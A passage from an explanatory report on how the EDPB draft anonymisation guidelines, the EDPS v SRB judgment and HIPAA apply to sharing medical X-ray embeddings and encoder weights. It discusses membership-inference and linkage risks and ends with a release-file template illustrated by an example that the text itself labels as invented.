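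The EDPB took comments on its draft anonymisation guidelines until 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. The final text will replace guidance from 2014, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The law may also change. The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) notes that EU talks on a wider bill, the Digital Omnibus, have touched on the definition of personal data.

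The draft has three tests. The last two columns apply them to the main things a custodian might share.

| Test | The data passes if | File of embeddings | Encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No unique combination of values belongs to one person | Fails, because almost every embedding is unique | Probably passes, because no weight belongs to one person |
| No linkage | Nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere | Fails if another scan of the person has a similar embedding | Probably passes, because there are no individual records to match |
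| No inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it | Fails if a probe reveals a sensitive attribute of an identifiable person | Fails if an attack identifies a member and membership matters |

Data that passes all three is anonymous, and data that fails one may still be, but the custodian has to check whether the failure lets someone single out a person. For instance, an embedding may be unique without anyone being able to connect it to a patient. That is less safe to assume for brain scans, since one encoder's embeddings linked 92% of scans taken at least a year apart.

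An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge about the population. The EDPB suggests testing this dependence by remaking the data without the person's records and seeing whether the inference still works. For an encoder, the equivalent test is to retrain it without the person's records and compare the two results. Differential privacy limits how much they can differ.

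For embeddings, this check seems stricter than the conditional audits described earlier, which ignore what the permitted diagnosis reveals. Deleting a patient's row also deletes the diagnosis, so an attacker could no longer use it to guess that the patient had a chest tube. A file with no conditional leakage could therefore still fail the no-inference test if the patient is identifiable.

### Membership inference and AI models in the draft

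The EDPB treats membership inference as a possible breach of the no-inference test. In its example, someone works out that an apparently anonymous dataset about a rowing club includes Alex's data, and so learns that Alex is a member. It also applies the test to AI models, because an attacker may be able to query a model with some facts about a person and obtain new ones. The EDPB sets no numerical limit on an attack's success.

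Under the EDPB's draft, a low average risk is not enough, because an attack can succeed against a single person and the protection has to work for everyone in the data. But an attack counts as successful only if the attacker can tell when an inference is right. For example, the EDPB does not count it as a breach if someone infers the salaries of all of a company's employees but gets only one right and can't tell which.

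A search in which 5.7% of accusations are right resembles the salary example, but an attack that is 96% reliable for a few patients does not. The cases in between are less clear. The EDPB asks whether the attacker could be confident enough to treat people differently. An insurer might do that at 40% confidence, so this standard seems lower than the 95% in the critical review.

The EDPB and the review also disagree about cost. The EDPB writes that time and cost would not generally prevent anyone from running existing techniques, and it expects AI agents to make those techniques even cheaper. This is a fair description of training a probe on a file of embeddings but a poor one of training hundreds of shadow encoders on hospital scans, where the review's objection is still reasonable.

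### When the same embeddings are personal for only one recipient

A custodian can apply the tests in two ways. In the simplified approach, it ignores differences between recipients and assumes that somebody can use any existing way to identify someone. This may lead it to treat anonymous data as personal, but rarely the reverse. In the contextual approach, it examines what each recipient could realistically do. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and moving to the contextual one if the data fails the tests.

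Suppose a hospital sends the same file of X-ray embeddings, without names, to a software company and to a neighbouring hospital. The company has no X-rays of these patients and no realistic way to get any. The neighbour has treated some of them, and can run the public encoder on its own X-rays to find those patients in the file. The embeddings may be anonymous for the company, but they are personal data for the neighbour. If the company were likely to pass the file to the neighbour, the embeddings would be personal data for the company too.

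The EDPB doesn't treat a contract that forbids the company from identifying patients as equivalent to a legal prohibition, and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures. The custodian also has to consider thieves if the file is poorly secured, and relatives if it contains genetic data. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that relatives' genetic information can help to identify someone in a file, even if the relatives never receive that file.

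This approach follows the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to an outside firm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB had not told these people about the firm. The SRB replied that it had no duty to name the firm as a recipient, because the comments were anonymous for the firm.

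The Court accepted that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But it rejected the SRB's defence, because the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and at that point the data was personal for the SRB. Similarly, a hospital that still has the original X-rays may have to tell patients which organisations will receive their embeddings, even if none of those organisations could identify the patients. A recipient that only processes the embeddings on the hospital's behalf, such as a cloud provider, can't treat the embeddings as anonymous either, because the test is whether the hospital can identify the patients.

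### US health privacy rules

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare organisations and their business associates, and gives them two ways to de-identify data. Under Safe Harbor, an organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small.

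Expert Determination suits embeddings better than Safe Harbor because removing names and dates does not change what an embedding reveals. It is also closer to the EU's approach. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that evidence of linkage could undermine a claim of no actual knowledge, although how this applies to models is legally uncertain. A hospital whose own linkage test succeeds should therefore be wary of relying on Safe Harbor.

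### The release file

A release file records what the custodian tested and why it decided to share the model or withhold it. The EDPB asks custodians to document their testing and keep the documentation. The file should contain the threat model, the tests and their results, the worst-affected groups, the defences, the residual risk and a date for retesting. The custodian should write down the threat model and the level of risk it will accept before seeing any results.

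The worst-affected groups are easy to leave out, because finding them takes extra work. Knolle and colleagues examined the 1% of records most exposed to membership inference. In a mammography dataset, findings suspicious for cancer were about 13 times as common in that 1% as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained only to predict breast density. In emergency records, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common in the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) explains that differential privacy can reduce accuracy most for small groups, so the custodian should record accuracy for each group too.

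A list of exposed individuals from one test is less reliable than a comparison of groups. When Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues tested the Likelihood-Ratio Attack, the records it flagged at very low false-positive rates changed a great deal between training runs, while the overall ranking was more stable.

**This example and all its numbers are invented.** Four hospitals in a region with two million adults have trained a chest X-ray encoder by masked reconstruction on images from 80,000 patients. They want to share its weights with a university and a neighbouring hospital. They also want to share embeddings of 20,000 later patients for research on pneumothorax.

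| Entry | Encoder weights | File of embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | The 80,000 training patients | The 20,000 later patients |
| Threat model | A recipient has the weights and a named person's X-ray, but knows no members | Both recipients have the encoder; only the neighbouring hospital has X-rays of people in the file |
| Tests run | Membership attacks on 8,000 members and 8,000 patients held out at random; the best finds 1.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate | Chest-tube probe within each diagnosis, after erasure: AUROC 0.74. Linkage using X-rays from later visits: correct in 45% of searches |
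| Worst-affected group | Patients with a tracheostomy: AUROC 0.61, against 0.52 overall | Patients with spinal implants: linkage correct in 83% of searches |
| Defences | Patient-level differential privacy with an epsilon of 4.4; contract forbidding attacks and onward sharing | TC-LEACE; secure environment with no outside X-rays; only linear classifiers may leave |
| Residual risk | A positive result raises the chance of membership from 4% to 6%, or to 28% at the proven limit | The university could infer chest tubes for unnamed patients; the neighbouring hospital could do so for patients it can name |
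| Decision | Share with both | Share with the university only |
| Retest by | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

Before testing, the hospitals agreed that if an attacker knew nothing else about a person, a positive result should never make that person's membership more likely than not. The weights meet this standard even at the proven limit, which also covers the patients with a tracheostomy. Membership would reveal only that a person once had a chest X-ray at one of four large hospitals. If the encoder had been trained only on data from HIV patients, the same 28% would be a good reason not to share it.

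The neighbouring hospital could link many of its own patients to the file and then infer a past treatment, so the embeddings are personal data for that hospital. Linkage would be much harder for the university, which has no X-rays of these patients and can't bring any into the secure environment. The embeddings may therefore be anonymous for the university, but the four hospitals still have to treat them as personal data and tell patients about the sharing. The university could still infer that a patient had a chest tube without knowing who the patient is, and the hospitals have to accept that risk or withhold the file.

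Organisations should retest early if someone publishes a stronger attack, a recipient suffers a breach, or another release covers the same patients. If the embeddings fail a retest, organisations can close the secure environment. They cannot recall the weights once shared, so they should require a wider margin of safety before sharing them.
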